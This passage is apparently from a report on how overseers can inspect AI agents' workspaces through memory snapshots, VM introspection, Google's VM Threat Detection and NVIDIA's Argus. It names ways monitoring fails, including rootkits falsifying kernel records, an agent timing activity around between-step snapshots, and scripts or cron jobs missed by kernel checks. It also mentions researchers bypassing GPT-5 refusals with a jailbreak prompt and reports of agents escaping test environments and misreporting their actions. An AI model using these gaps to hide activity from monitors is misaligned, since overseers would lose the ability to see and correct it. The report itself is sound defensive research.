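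Some of the most useful evidence about AI agents may not require the kernel's records. Satter, Salmon and colleagues (2026) built MCPRecon, which recovers an agent's tool calls from a memory snapshot. It looks for messages in the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI agents to tools. These messages have a fixed structure, and each request shares an identifier with its response, so MCPRecon can match a call's arguments with its result even if someone has deleted the logs. In tests with several real applications, Satter and colleagues found that the messages remained in memory and that MCPRecon could reconstruct them reliably.

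This could show an overseer which tool call started a suspicious process, but only if the messages passed through the memory in the snapshot. If the harness runs elsewhere and doesn't use the protocol to communicate with the workspace, the snapshot may not contain any messages.

### Language models as analysts

Volatility prints long tables, and someone has to decide what in them is suspicious. Sanna and colleagues tested whether language models could help. They ran ransomware in a Windows 11 virtual machine. On an emulated Android device, they ran fake versions of popular apps and, for comparison, the genuine ones. They copied each machine's memory five times during the first minute, ran a fixed set of Volatility plug-ins on the copies and gave the output to two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. The models had to explain the output, list signs of an attack and classify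 the program.

Using Volatility 3's output, GPT-4o-mini classified programs on the Android images with an average accuracy of 93%. On Windows, its verdicts were more consistent than Gemini's, but both models often disagreed with VirusTotal, a service that checks files against many antivirus programs. Sanna and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the different kinds of evidence involved, so it doesn't show which verdicts were right.

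The Android result comes from a small sample and a single kernel configuration. The models also relied partly on process names, which may help identify a fake app but would be a poor clue to a script that an AI agent has just written and named. Sanna and colleagues warn that memory contains passwords and encryption keys in readable form, so an analyst who sends it to a commercial model discloses them.

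The models in that study only read the output. Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, tested AI agents that chose and ran the forensic tools themselves. Their benchmark, SIABENCH, has 25 investigations with 229 questions, taken from websites that train security analysts. Seven of the investigations, with 60 questions in total, involve memory or disk images. The model could open a command line, run Volatility and other tools, and install more. After each command, a summariser cut the output down to the important findings. Jajodia and colleagues scored eleven models by the share of questions each answered correctly in an investigation, averaged across investigations.

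| Model | Four easy memory investigations | Two medium | One hard | Fully solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 87% | 85% | 33% | 3 of 7 |
| GPT-5 | 86% | 82% | 27% | 2 of 7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77% | 65% | 53% | 1 of 7 |
| GPT-4o | 61% | 60% | 33% | 1 of 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 24% | 5% | 0% | 0 of 7 |

The results improved quickly from one generation of models to the next, and all eleven models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do better. The hard column covers one investigation with 15 questions, which is too few to rank the models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered eight of them, and its successor answered five.

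How the models failed also matters to an overseer, because most of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's failures were wrong answers that looked finished. Over all 229 questions, it answered 11.5% wrongly, ran out of attempts on 5.2% and gave up on 1.6%. Errors also spread, because later questions often depended on earlier ones. The summariser raised GPT-5's average score in memory work from 65% to 76%. GPT-5 also stopped on some tasks with policy errors, which Jajodia and colleagues got around with a jailbreak prompt. An overseer would need a model whose provider permits malware analysis.

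Solutions to the investigations are available online, so the models may have been trained on them. Jajodia and colleagues reworded the descriptions and renamed the files to reduce this risk. They also tested three models on newer investigations and got broadly similar results, but those investigations all concerned network traffic, so the memory scores were not checked in this way.

In a related task, *SecRespond* (2026) gives AI agents read-only disk snapshots from ten compromised cloud machines, including logs, changed settings and leftover files, and requires a forensic report and a repair plan. An overseer would need similar analysis to find staged payloads and persistence mechanisms on a workspace's disk.

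In both benchmarks, however, every machine or memory image that the AI agent examines comes from a real or staged attack. SIABENCH tests false alarms, but only for network alerts. Most workspaces an overseer inspects would presumably contain nothing worse than clean-up scripts and forgotten background jobs, and neither benchmark measures how often a model would mistake these for an attack.

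## The 2014 review of whether introspection can trust what it reads

Volatility, Virtuoso and VMST can recover a process list from raw memory, but only if the guest's kernel still keeps its records in the expected way. Jain and colleagues at Stony Brook University examined how much of introspection research depends on conditions like this. Their review, *SoK*, cites 94 works and covers the twelve years after researchers first described the semantic gap. It deals with what an observer can infer from memory and processor registers, and leaves out disks and network traffic.

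Jain and colleagues sort introspection systems by where the monitor runs, when it inspects the guest, whether it can prevent violations or only detect them, and what the system assumes about the guest. Their main finding is that every existing solution to the semantic gap relied on the guest's operating system being benign, although the usual reason for introspection is that it might not be. Many papers never stated this assumption, so readers had to infer it from the design.

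### What each technique assumes

| Technique | Where the monitor runs | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Experts describe the kernel's records by hand, as in early forensic tools | The hypervisor, a second virtual machine or separate hardware | The kernel is a known version and is not actively malicious |
| Software learns the records from source code or a training copy | The same places | The training copy was benign, the guest behaves like it, and attacks last long enough for a periodic search |
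| The hypervisor places monitoring code in the guest and protects it | Inside the guest | The guest runs the code and gives it accurate information |
| Trusted tools run on the guest's data, as in Virtuoso and VMST | A second virtual machine | A benign copy of the operating system behaves exactly like the guest's |
| The hypervisor protects the kernel's code | The hypervisor | The kernel was benign at first, and an administrator can recognise safe additions to it |

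Introspection most clearly ends up trusting the guest again when the monitoring code runs inside it. The hypervisor can stop an intruder from altering that code, but if the code gets its list of processes from the guest kernel, it has to rely on whatever the kernel returns. In slides about the review, Jain and colleagues call the field's assumptions "sometimes generous and fragile".

Several of the assumptions are reasonable for an AI agent's workspace. An operator who starts every workspace from one saved image has a clean copy of the kernel to compare with, and good reason to think the kernel was benign at the start. The kernel is less certain to be benign after an AI agent has run commands for several hours. That depends mainly on whether the commands could load code into the kernel or write to its memory. If they could not, a tool that works only when the guest's kernel is benign may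 be good enough. *Introspections on the Semantic Gap*, a shorter 2015 article by Jain, Baig and colleagues, similarly argues that such tools can be useful in practice because operating systems are often benign.

### The weak and strong problems

Jain and colleagues noticed that researchers used "semantic gap" for two different problems, and named each one. The weak semantic gap problem is to build a tool that correctly interprets a guest's memory, assuming the guest's operating system is not malicious. The strong semantic gap problem is to interpret that memory when the operating system may have been built or altered to mislead the tool.

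The weak problem takes a lot of work to solve. In one running Linux kernel, researchers found a core set of 29,488 records of 231 types, and a new version of Linux comes out every two or three months. But developers can find the correct interpretation in the source code, the debugging information or the behaviour of a clean copy, and they can check their tool against the guest's own output. Jain and colleagues considered this problem largely solved because systems such as Virtuoso and VMST had automated much of the work, but some kernels may lack a working tool. In *VMIaaS* (2024), Sentanoe still described the semantic gap as an ongoing challenge and used machine learning to find encryption keys in memory.

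No such reference exists for the strong problem. A tool learns what normal records look like from a clean kernel, and software that controls the guest may be able to keep its records looking normal while doing something else. Jain and colleagues required that a solution not assume the guest was benign while the tool was learning, and not rely on the kernel's source code without checking that the running guest follows it. They knew of no system that met both requirements.

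### When the kernel's code has changed

All the tools in the review depend on the kernel's code staying as it was when their developers built them. Rootkits have broken this assumption by changing the code, or the stored addresses that determine which code the kernel runs next, so that the kernel leaves things out of its reports. *Kernel-level Rootkit Detection, Prevention and Behavior Profiling* (Nadim, Lee and Akopian, 2023) places such rootkits in the second generation. First-generation rootkits replaced program files on disk, and tools that check files detected them easily.

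Hypervisors can protect the kernel's main code well by making it read-only and letting the guest load only approved modules. The research hypervisors SecVisor and NICKLE both prevent any page of kernel memory from being writable and executable at once. But someone has to approve the modules, and an administrator may not be able to tell whether a driver is malicious. A workspace probably needs few drivers, so its operator could keep the approved list short.

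Addresses that the kernel stores among its ordinary data are harder to protect. They rarely change, but they often share a page of memory with values that change all the time, and hypervisors protect whole pages. A system called Lares protected such pages anyway, which slowed the guest substantially. HookSafe moved the addresses to a read-only area, which required modifying the kernel. Its developers found the addresses by watching a running system, so they could have missed any that the system didn't use during that time.

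An overseer with a snapshot can compare memory with known good values instead of protecting it from changes. Copilot, a 2004 system, copied a computer's memory through a separate card installed in it, and a second machine compared hashes of the kernel's code and certain stored addresses with known good values. For a workspace, those values could come from the operator's image. This check covers only the addresses whose correct values the overseer knows.

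### When the kernel's records are false or rearranged

Kernel data can also be misleading when all the kernel's code is intact. Two of the rootkits in Fu and Lin's tests removed running processes from the kernel's process list. Nadim and colleagues consider such changes harder to detect than changed code, because the kernel constantly alters these records. They also consider such changes extremely difficult to make, because a mistake can crash the machine.

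The usual defence is to find rules that hold in every healthy kernel and search memory for violations. For example, every process the kernel schedules should also be in the process list. Lycosid, a system from 2008, compares the page table the processor is using with the one in the process's record. These rules can expose a hidden process without knowledge of the program involved.

However, the search has to cover all of the guest's memory, because a false record may be outside the places where the kernel normally keeps its records. Defenders also have to work out the rules in advance. Linux has several hundred types of record, but many papers deal with only a few. Jain and colleagues doubted that a defender could ever be confident of having found every rule that matters, and expected this kind of defence to be best effort.

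Some researchers make the search harder to evade. On a test machine, they change a record's fields and note which changes crash the kernel. They then build a signature for that type of record using only values the kernel needs to keep running. An intruder who changes one of those values to avoid the search also crashes the guest. Such a signature should not miss a usable record, but it can match memory that isn't a record, so someone has to weed out the false matches.

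In 2010, researchers showed that a compromised kernel could arrange its records in a different layout from the one introspection tools expect. A tool with the correct kernel profile then reads the wrong values, and rules about those values no longer help. The published defence works indirectly, by preventing changes to the code the kernel runs, since the kernel has to run different code before it can use a different layout. This defence doesn't cover a kernel that was malicious from the beginning and behaved normally only while the tool was learning. An operator who built the workspace's kernel has less reason to worry about that than a cloud company whose customers bring their own.

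Even a correctly read record may be misleading. Jain and colleagues note in their 2015 article that it's hard to verify whether the program name in a process record describes what the process is actually running. They also mention rootkits that run inside an ordinary process. In such a case, an overseer can have a complete process list and still see no reason to look further.

### When the observer looks at the wrong moment

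A snapshot contains only what exists when the overseer takes it. If a process runs for 2 seconds in every 60, a snapshot at a random moment has a 1 in 30 chance of containing it. With 30 snapshots at independent random moments, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − (29/30)<sup>30</sup>, or about 64%. Reaching a 90% chance takes 68 snapshots.

More frequent inspection catches more short-lived processes but adds overhead. Jain and colleagues cite a system that took 50 milliseconds to search memory and kept its overhead to 1% by searching every 5 seconds. A process that ran once for 2 seconds would have a 2 in 5 chance of running during a search. To catch every such process, the system would have to search every 2 seconds, which would raise the overhead to 2.5% if it grows in proportion to search frequency. Catching every process that lasts a tenth of a second would raise it to 50%.

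These figures do not apply to snapshots taken only between an AI agent's steps, because those snapshots are not randomly timed. Suppose that in each 60-second step, commands run for 20 seconds, then the model computes for 40 seconds while the workspace keeps running. The overseer takes a snapshot each time the commands finish.

| What runs in the workspace | Random snapshots that contain it | Snapshots between steps that contain it |
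|---|---|---|
| A process that runs for 2 seconds halfway through the commands | 1 in 30 | None |
| A process that starts 1 second before the commands finish and runs for 2 seconds | 1 in 30 | All |
| A background process that never stops | All | All |

More snapshots between steps would never reveal the process in the first row. Inspection between steps therefore works well for background processes but poorly for programs that start and finish within a step. Some of these programs leave traces. For example, the tool-call messages that Satter and colleagues recovered remained in memory after the calls. But an overseer can't count on finding such traces, and Sentanoe notes that some evidence, such as encryption keys, usually stays in memory only briefly.

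Jain and colleagues also warn that a rootkit able to predict a search could temporarily repair the kernel's records to avoid detection. In 2015 they knew of no work that had successfully exploited this, but they thought it deserved further investigation. An AI agent whose workspace is inspected after every step would not need to predict the timing, because its own tool calls determine when each step ends. The 1 in 30 figure holds only if the activity does not depend on the inspection schedule.

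Event-triggered checks like Livewire's avoid this problem for rare events. But checking every write to the kernel's records would be too slow, and it could still miss violations of rules that span several writes. This helps explain why 55 of the 64 projects that Bauman and colleagues surveyed could detect attacks and only 12 could prevent them.

Some researchers have built hardware that monitors the connection between processor and memory and can respond to a single write without slowing the guest much. *Neverland* (2019) says such designs need a separate microcontroller with its own private memory, a memory controller and a way to read main memory directly. Some also require the processor to empty its caches regularly, because they would otherwise miss changes that haven't reached main memory. The hardware still reads raw bytes, so the semantic gap remains. Without this hardware, transient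 attacks are hard to catch, and *Co-processor-based Behavior Monitoring* (2018) concludes that systems based on periodic snapshots in general cannot detect them.

Some evidence is a sequence of events, which a single snapshot cannot show. For example, an overseer might want to check that every packet leaving a workspace came from an open network connection. A packet may be gone by the time of the snapshot, and the kernel may have kept no record of which process sent it. A traffic log from outside the workspace would show that the packet existed, but not which process sent it.

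Pausing the guest doesn't solve every timing problem either. *Exploring VM Introspection* (2015) found in tests that pausing a guest before reading it does very little to improve consistency, though it substantially affects performance. A pause can still catch the kernel halfway through an update, and waiting to see whether a discrepancy persists gives an intruder more opportunity to act between observations. Jain and colleagues describe another remedy, taking snapshots only when no processor is running kernel code. This may be easier in a workspace that is waiting for its model than on a busy server, because its kernel is less active.

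### What has changed since 2014

Jain and colleagues suggested that researchers stop insisting on an unmodified guest. They took the idea from InkTag, which requires the guest's kernel to give the hypervisor evidence that it has handled a program's request correctly. The hypervisor can check this evidence without trusting the kernel. InkTag protects trusted programs from a malicious kernel, so it does not itself find hidden software. Bauman and colleagues wrote a year later that the approach still needed work. The main obstacle is persuading people to modify their operating systems. Operators of AI agents could do this more easily than most because they already choose the kernel in their images.

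Most later research has improved particular tools and checks. *HyBIS* (2016) compares later copies of a Windows guest's memory with an initial one. It doesn't need a complete set of kernel rules, but the initial copy has to be clean, and a working machine's memory changes so much that most differences will be harmless. In 2023, Nadim and colleagues sorted methods for finding kernel rootkits into six classes, including machine learning. They note that an attacker can evade a signature by slightly modifying the rootkit.

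*Detecting hidden kernel modules in memory snapshots* (2025) improves cross-view comparison for hidden kernel modules, which Fu and Lin's checks had missed, and provides a forensic tool. It also tries to find the malicious module itself, whereas most earlier work established only that an infection had occurred. Finding the module lets an overseer examine it instead of knowing only that something is wrong with the workspace.

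Inspection from outside the guest is still necessary, even with tools that run inside it. In *The Hidden Threat*, Stühn, Hilgert and Lambertz analysed 21 Linux rootkits and found limitations in the standard detection tools. According to *Unmasking the unseen*, a conference paper on modern Linux rootkits, identifying one typically requires memory forensics, kernel integrity checks or telemetry.

The strong problem has seen much less progress. *RealmEye*, from August 2026, still calls the semantic gap the central challenge of the field. The hypervisor has to be trustworthy too, and Bauman and colleagues had already listed several published attacks aimed at taking control at or below its level. An intruder who succeeds could falsify the snapshot itself, which would make any check on its contents unreliable.

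Bauman and colleagues also noted that some of a guest's data isn't in memory. When a guest runs short of memory, it moves some pages to disk, and Windows does this even with parts of its kernel. They knew of no tool working purely from outside the guest that had solved this problem. Only two of the systems they surveyed gave access to files on the guest's disk, and encryption inside the guest would defeat both. For AI agents' workspaces, this limited access to the disk may matter more than any rootkit, because staged payloads and persistence mechanisms are usually files.

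### How to read a clean result

An inspection can check whether the kernel's code is identical to the code in the operator's image, whether a scan of all memory finds the same processes as the kernel's list, and whether the page table in use belongs to a listed process. If all three checks pass and the hypervisor is sound, this is good evidence that no common kind of rootkit was hiding a process at that moment. The checks support one another because the scan depends on the kernel's layout, and a match with the image makes a changed layout less likely. Agreement between the scan and the kernel's list is much weaker evidence without the other two checks.

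A match can mean that nothing is hidden, or that something is hidden in a way no check covers. A persistent discrepancy is easier to interpret because it gives the overseer something specific to investigate, even if the rest of the guest's data can't be trusted.

How much a clean result should reassure an overseer also depends on how likely the inspection was to find what it was looking for. Suppose that 1% of workspaces contain the process that runs for 2 seconds in every 60. After one clean snapshot at a random moment, the probability that the inspected workspace contains it falls only to 0.97%. After 68 such snapshots, it is about 0.1%. Clean snapshots taken between steps may not lower it at all. If a scan would certainly find a background process, one clean snapshot rules it out at that moment.

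Most of this concerns concealment in the kernel, which an AI agent may never need. A script in an ordinary folder or a job in the normal scheduler can take effect later without hiding from the operating system. An inspection of the kernel alone would correctly find no tampering there, but would miss the script or job.

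## Google's memory scanning of cloud machines

Virtual Machine Threat Detection is a commercial introspection service for Google Cloud customers. It scans their virtual machines from the hypervisor, without a monitor inside the guest, and looks for cryptocurrency miners, kernel rootkits and known malware. Customers had turned it on for millions of machines by August 2022, according to *Announcing Virtual Machine Threat Detection now generally available to Cloud customers* (Peacock, 2022). Most of the systems Jain and colleagues reviewed were research prototypes, so Google's choice of checks is useful evidence of what works at scale.

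Google first scanned for cryptocurrency miners, which attackers install to profit at the machine owner's expense. Peacock's *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection* cites a Google report in which attackers had used 86% of compromised cloud machines for mining. The public preview of VM Threat Detection opened on 7 February 2022, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google Cloud protects VMs against cryptojacking with agentless threat detection service* (2022).

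According to Google Cloud's *Security Command Center release notes*, the miner checks became generally available in July 2022, after less than six months in preview. Eight kernel checks entered preview in March 2023, but seven of them didn't become generally available until June 2025. Disk scanning took four months, from January to May 2024. Google doesn't explain why the kernel checks took longer, but one likely reason is that healthy kernels vary between machines, while copies of a known program are mostly identical.

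### What the service scans

The service reads a guest's memory without pausing the machine, starting immediately after the customer creates it and repeating every 30 minutes. At least once a day, it also makes a temporary copy of the disk and scans that. Peacock mentions that Google stores scan results so it can scan smaller but more important parts of memory more often.

Peacock also writes that attackers "can not detect when we scan", but doesn't describe a test of this. Garfinkel and Rosenblum worried in 2003 that timing might reveal a monitor's activity. Google's scans use no processor time inside the guest, which should make them harder to notice.

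The first two columns below follow Google Cloud. The last two are inferences from how each check works.

| Check | What it compares | Would notice | Would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory hashes | Pages of running programs with pages of known miners | A known miner under a different name | A program that nobody has catalogued |
| Memory patterns | Memory with patterns typical of mining software | Some new miners that use a familiar algorithm | Programs that do anything other than mining |
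| Kernel hashes | The kernel's read-only memory with the expected contents | Changes to tables that should never change | False entries in records that change all the time |
| Kernel structures | Stored addresses and process records with what a healthy kernel should contain | Redirected system calls; some hidden processes | A hidden process that is asleep during the scan |
| Disk signatures | Executable files with known malware | Known malware that has never run | New programs, scheduled jobs and text instructions |

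### Finding known programs in memory

The service recognises miners by comparing hashes of memory pages with hashes from known mining programs. It also searches for patterns with YARA, a widely used format for rules that describe malicious software. Google Cloud's *Use Virtual Machine Threat Detection* lists 70 miners and related programs that the hashes cover, and ten YARA rules. One sample finding uses the hashes to identify version 6.12.2 of XMRig, a common miner, and gives the process number, the program's location and the arguments it was started with.

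Some of the YARA rules describe a mining algorithm instead of a particular program, so a newly written miner could trigger one if it used the same algorithm. The service also considers processor use and performance counter readings, and can report that an unknown miner may be running. Mining is unusually suited to this kind of detection because it repeats a distinctive calculation for hours. A staged payload has no comparable pattern, because it could do almost anything and might do nothing until triggered.

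Pattern matching can also flag legitimate software. Peacock describes a customer's antivirus program that looked up the addresses of many mining services to protect the machine from them. Google's rules identified the program as a miner. Livewire had a similar problem when it searched all of memory for the word "adore".

### Checking the kernel

For the kernel checks, Google Cloud infers the guest's operating system to locate the kernel's code, read-only data and other important structures. It then checks the read-only memory against hashes computed in advance for that kernel image. Copilot took the same approach in 2004, using a separate card instead of the hypervisor.

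Other checks examine addresses that determine which code the kernel runs when a program makes a system call, a device raises an interrupt or a tracing tool is in use. Each address should point to the kernel's own code or to a loaded module. The service reports any address that points elsewhere, and any kernel code in an unexpected place. These checks appear to assume that a module in the expected region is legitimate. An operator with a short list of approved modules could separately check the loaded modules against it.

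Another finding covers processes that are in the scheduler's queue but missing from the process list. Fu and Lin compared the two in 2012 to catch processes that rootkits had removed from the list. This should work well for a hidden miner, which is nearly always running or ready to run. But if a hidden process is awake for one second in every minute, and its timing is independent of the scans, a day's 48 scans have only about a 55% chance of catching it.

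The eighth kernel check, which reported unexpected changes to the kernel's code, never became generally available, and Google shut it down on 2 June 2025. Google Cloud's *Deprecations and shut down features* gives only a general reason for such decisions, that a detector has become redundant or lost relevance. False alarms may have contributed, because administrators can legitimately change a running kernel's code to fix a security flaw (livepatching). Google Cloud still describes hashing the kernel's code but no longer lists a separate finding for a mismatch, so customers can't assume that every change to existing kernel code will produce an alert.

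### Scanning the disk

The disk scan examines executable files for signatures of known malware. Each finding includes the file's location, size and hash. Of the service's checks, this one comes closest to finding a staged payload, because the file doesn't have to run first. The scan might skip a script if the system doesn't treat it as executable, and it would almost certainly skip a text file of instructions for an AI agent.

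None of the service's findings covers scheduled jobs or start-up entries. Google Cloud lists a check for suspicious changes to cron, the usual Linux scheduler, under a separate service for containers. That check entered preview in July 2025.

Since March 2025, Google has also offered a preview of disk scanning for machines on AWS. Memory scanning isn't available there because it needs Google's hypervisor.

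### Exclusions and accuracy

Memory scanning works best on Linux machines with x86 processors. The miner checks have limited coverage of Windows, the rootkit checks don't support it, and the service doesn't support Arm processors. It also excludes confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts. On disks, Google Cloud scans only three types of partition (vfat, ext2 and ext4) and can't scan disks encrypted with keys that customers supply or manage.

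Google publishes no detection rate or false alarm rate for any of the checks. Peacock says only that the service had uncovered "multiple attacks, and a few surprising false positives". Without these rates, an overseer can't calculate how much a clean scan should lower the probability that a machine is compromised.

Under Google Cloud's *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program*, customers whose machines suffer an undetected mining attack can claim up to $1 million in credits over 12 months. This suggests that Google has some confidence in its ability to detect miners. But it doesn't show how well the memory scanner works, because an alert about leaked credentials or a suspicious log-in also counts as notifying the customer, even if the scanner finds nothing. The programme covers only mining, and customers must follow a list of security practices to qualify.

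### From an alert to a decision

The service detects signs of kernel tampering automatically, but people have to interpret them. When the service reports unexpected kernel code, Google Cloud recommends reading the finding's details, checking the cloud logs for signs of intrusion, reviewing the machine's permissions and network settings, inspecting the machine itself, researching the attack method and then choosing a response.

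Google Cloud's *Inspect a VM for signs of kernel memory tampering* demonstrates the inspection on a machine infected with Diamorphine, a well-known Linux rootkit that runs as a kernel module. The rootkit sets off three findings: an unexpected system call handler, unexpected kernel modules and a change to read-only data. The example and the guide's general instructions together amount to the following work:

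1. The investigator lists the loaded modules and compares them with those on similar machines. Diamorphine is missing from the list.
2. The investigator searches the kernel's log, which still contains a message from when the module was loaded. On some Linux systems, another message reports that the module failed signature verification.
3. The investigator checks a second place where Linux records modules and finds an entry for Diamorphine. The disagreement between the two records is a cross-view comparison, made entirely inside the guest.
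4. The investigator looks for livepatching and antivirus software, since both can cause false alarms.
5. The investigator reviews the running processes, checks for other security findings and confirms that the machine is running the expected kernel version.
6. The investigator records certain system calls and looks for odd behaviour. In Google's example, a signal that appeared in the audit log before the infection no longer appears afterwards.

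The last comparison was possible because Google's staff had recorded the machine's behaviour before installing the rootkit. An investigator who encounters the rootkit for the first time would need a clean machine to compare with. Other findings give an investigator even less information. In Google's sample finding for a process missing from the process list, the field for process details is empty. Google Cloud suggests examining scheduler statistics for odd patterns, but warns that these "might not directly indicate a malware problem".

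A more basic weakness is that all these commands run inside the guest. Google detects the tampering from outside, but the investigator then relies on output from a kernel that may have been altered to return false information. This works for Diamorphine because it leaves traces in the log and in the second record of modules. If a rootkit removed those traces, the investigator would have an alert but no evidence inside the guest to support it.

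Inspecting a live machine can also damage the evidence. Google Cloud provides a script that automates many of the commands and describes it as only reading information, but the script also installs diagnostic packages, which changes both disk and memory. Google Cloud suggests making a backup for forensic analysis only in the final step, after the inspection. By then, the investigator may already have stopped the machine and lost its memory. An overseer who can copy a paused workspace could save its memory and disk before running anything, and do much of the analysis on the copy.

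The final step includes contacting the machine's owner and possibly replacing the machine. The alert stays open until someone closes it, because the service can't determine whether the threat has gone or has changed to avoid detection. An operator of AI agents can easily replace a workspace by starting another from the saved image. That may restore a clean kernel, but it doesn't show what the agent was doing or whether it would do the same again.

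### How the checks would fit an AI agent's workspace

Google's documentation for the service doesn't discuss AI agents' workspaces, so this comparison is inference. The kernel checks should transfer well because a workspace's operator may have only one image to handle and knows whether anyone uses livepatching, while Google has to recognise many customers' kernels.

The signature checks would be much less useful. They would detect XMRig if an AI agent downloaded it, and known malware if an attacker tricked the agent into installing it. But like Livewire's signature check, they would miss a script that the agent had just written. Someone usually has to obtain and analyse a program before they can build a signature for it, and an AI agent can write a new program for each task.

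Google's timetable also suits long-lived servers better than short-lived workspaces. If an operator deletes a workspace after 20 minutes, its only memory scan may be the one right after creation, when the AI agent has done little or nothing. A workspace that lasts four hours has about a 1 in 6 chance of getting the daily disk scan, if that scan comes at a random time. A suspended workspace may get no memory scans, because the service scans running machines. An operator could avoid these gaps by scanning after certain steps instead of every half hour.

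When an operator runs several workspaces inside one cloud machine, Google's kernel checks cover the kernel that containers share, but probably not the separate kernels of microVMs.

Google also sells protection for AI agents that run on its own platform. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* describes a service that reports attacks in near-real time, including malicious programs, malicious scripts and attempts to break out of a container. Because it reports attacks during execution, the service could catch a short-lived program that periodic scans would miss. In August 2026, Google Cloud added detectors for malicious "skills" (add-on capabilities for AI agents), but these recognise only programs that Google's threat researchers have already labelled as malicious.

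An older check in Google's container service may be the most relevant alternative to a signature. Since 2021, Google Cloud has used language processing to judge whether scripts for Bash, a common Linux command-line program, are malicious. Such a check can at least be applied to a script that nobody has seen before. Google applies it when the script runs, but an overseer could in principle use a similar check on scripts on a paused workspace's disk before they have run.

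## NVIDIA's hardware monitor for machines that run agents

Google built its memory scanner for cloud machines in general, while the chip company NVIDIA promotes a similar service, DOCA Argus, expressly for machines that run AI agents. Argus reads a Linux machine's memory from a separate processor on the network card and reports hidden processes, unapproved programs and other possible signs of an attack. Evertiq's *NVIDIA brings cybersecurity to every AI factory* (2025) reported its launch on 2 May 2025. NVIDIA then presented Argus as protection for AI data centres, and in autumn 2026 made it part of a platform for controlling AI agents.

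### Argus in the Open Agent Safety Platform

NVIDIA announced the Open Agent Safety Platform on 28 September 2026. In its launch post, NVIDIA (2026) cites recent reports from several leading AI developers that their agents had broken out of test environments and reached systems that should have been closed to them. Some of these agents had also misreported what they did. NVIDIA concludes that safety controls have to be independent of the agent, much as a web browser confines a page without trusting its code.

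The platform has a software layer and an optional hardware layer. The software layer, OpenShell, is an open-source program that runs each AI agent in its own workspace. *NVIDIA Launches Open Platform to Secure Autonomous AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that a supervisor checks each workspace's outgoing requests against a policy, while kernel controls limit what the agent can do with files and processes. *NVIDIA OpenShell* (Agent Security Index) adds that the agent never receives real credentials and that OpenShell logs every allow or deny decision.

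OpenShell runs on the same machine as the AI agent, so software that took over that machine's kernel could presumably defeat it. NVIDIA designed the hardware layer, Sentry, to keep working in that case. Sentry runs on BlueField-4, a data processing unit, essentially a network card with its own processor and software. *Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (NVIDIA, 2026) describes a gateway called DOCA Tower, which inspects the agent's network traffic, and Argus, which inspects the memory of the agent's machine. The card sits on the machine's only path to the model. This setup is part of a reference architecture that NVIDIA (2026) published on 21 October for agents that work for hours and start other agents.

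The combination may be more useful to an overseer than either part, because Sentry has access to both the workspace's memory and the conversation with the model, which a workspace snapshot usually lacks. If the model asks for a test run and Argus then finds a process that no tool call explains, the overseer can compare the two records. NVIDIA also writes that Sentry can contain an AI agent within milliseconds. That figure describes how fast the card can act, not how soon Argus notices a problem.

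Mascellino reports that more than 100 organisations, including Anthropic and Microsoft, are working with the platform. The hardware layer is optional, so this figure doesn't show how many of them use Argus.

### How Argus reads a machine

NVIDIA's *DOCA Argus Service Guide* describes the following procedure:

1. Argus identifies the version of the Linux kernel and selects a matching kernel profile.
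2. The card reads selected parts of the machine's memory by direct memory access, which lets a device read memory without using the machine's main processor.
3. Argus decodes the bytes into processes, threads, open files, network connections and other objects.
4. A policy engine discards irrelevant activity and compares the rest with its rules.
5. If something matches a rule, Argus reports either an event, which only describes what happened, or an alert, which calls for investigation.

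Argus then waits for a set time and scans again. Like Copilot in 2004, it reads memory through a separate card, but it reconstructs much more of what the machine is doing than Copilot did.

Analysts can make a profile for Argus by hand with dwarf2json, which they also use for Volatility, but they seldom need to because Argus can now generate the profile automatically. NVIDIA's *Changes and New Features*, a set of release notes, describes this as profiling the operating system from the kernel's own structures. Automation helps operators with many kernel versions. But if the kernel's layout has already been altered to mislead observers, a profile derived from it could be wrong too. Jain and colleagues had warned about learning from a machine that might not be benign. Operators can avoid this risk by giving Argus a profile prepared in advance from the workspace's image.

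In a longer post on its security products, NVIDIA calls memory "the authoritative source of truth for system activity", which is only partly right. A program has to be in memory to run, so memory is a better source than a log that an intruder can edit. But Argus relies on the kernel's records, which a compromised kernel can falsify. Placing the monitor on a separate card protects the monitor but not those records. The records can also change during a scan because Argus reads a running machine.

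Argus lets the operator set the delay between scans in minutes, seconds or milliseconds, so it inspects at intervals, although NVIDIA describes it as working in real time. With one brief scan per second, a command that lasts a fifth of a second has about a 1 in 5 chance of running during a scan. Many of an AI agent's commands, such as listing a directory, are that short. Argus can still catch programs that start and finish within one step, which snapshots between steps would miss.

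Argus can also recover some finished commands, along with the time of each, from the history that Bash keeps in memory. Argus supports only Bash, which normally keeps a history only in interactive sessions. Many harnesses start a new non-interactive Bash process for each tool call, so the history may be empty even after an AI agent has run hundreds of commands.

### What the alerts cover

The newest guide lists 14 kinds of alert and a larger number of events. The table lists those closest to an overseer's three targets, along with their ordinary causes in a workspace. The last column is inference from how AI agents and programming tools work.

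| Message | Level | Relevant to | Possible ordinary cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process Hidden | High alert | Hidden process | A process that starts or ends during the scan |
| Foreign Binary Executed | High alert | Staged payload, once it runs | A program the AI agent has just compiled |
| Foreign Library Loaded | High alert | Staged payload, once a program loads it | A newly installed package |
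| New Executable Anonymous Memory Mapped | Warning event | Payload that exists only in memory | A language runtime that compiles code while running it |
| File Descriptor File Content Change | Medium alert | Staged payload or persistence mechanism | Any edit to a file |
| Reverse Shell Detected | High alert | Remote control of the workspace | A harness that sends commands over the network |
| Kernel Module Loaded | Information event | Rootkit | A driver that loads normally |

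NVIDIA says only that Argus's hidden-process alert reports a process "in a hidden state", and doesn't explain how Argus detects one. Google names the two lists that its equivalent check compares, so an overseer can work out what that check would miss. Without this information for Argus, an overseer can't tell which methods of hiding it covers, so the absence of an alert is hard to interpret.

Argus finds staged payloads mainly when something uses them. The two "foreign" alerts occur only when a program runs or a library loads. The file-change alert can come earlier, after a process has opened a file for writing and closed it. It includes hashes of the file, which an overseer could look up in a database of known malware. But an AI agent that writes software might set off this alert hundreds of times a day, and the alert might miss a file that a process opens and closes between two scans. A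 file that was already in the image produces no message if nothing touches it.

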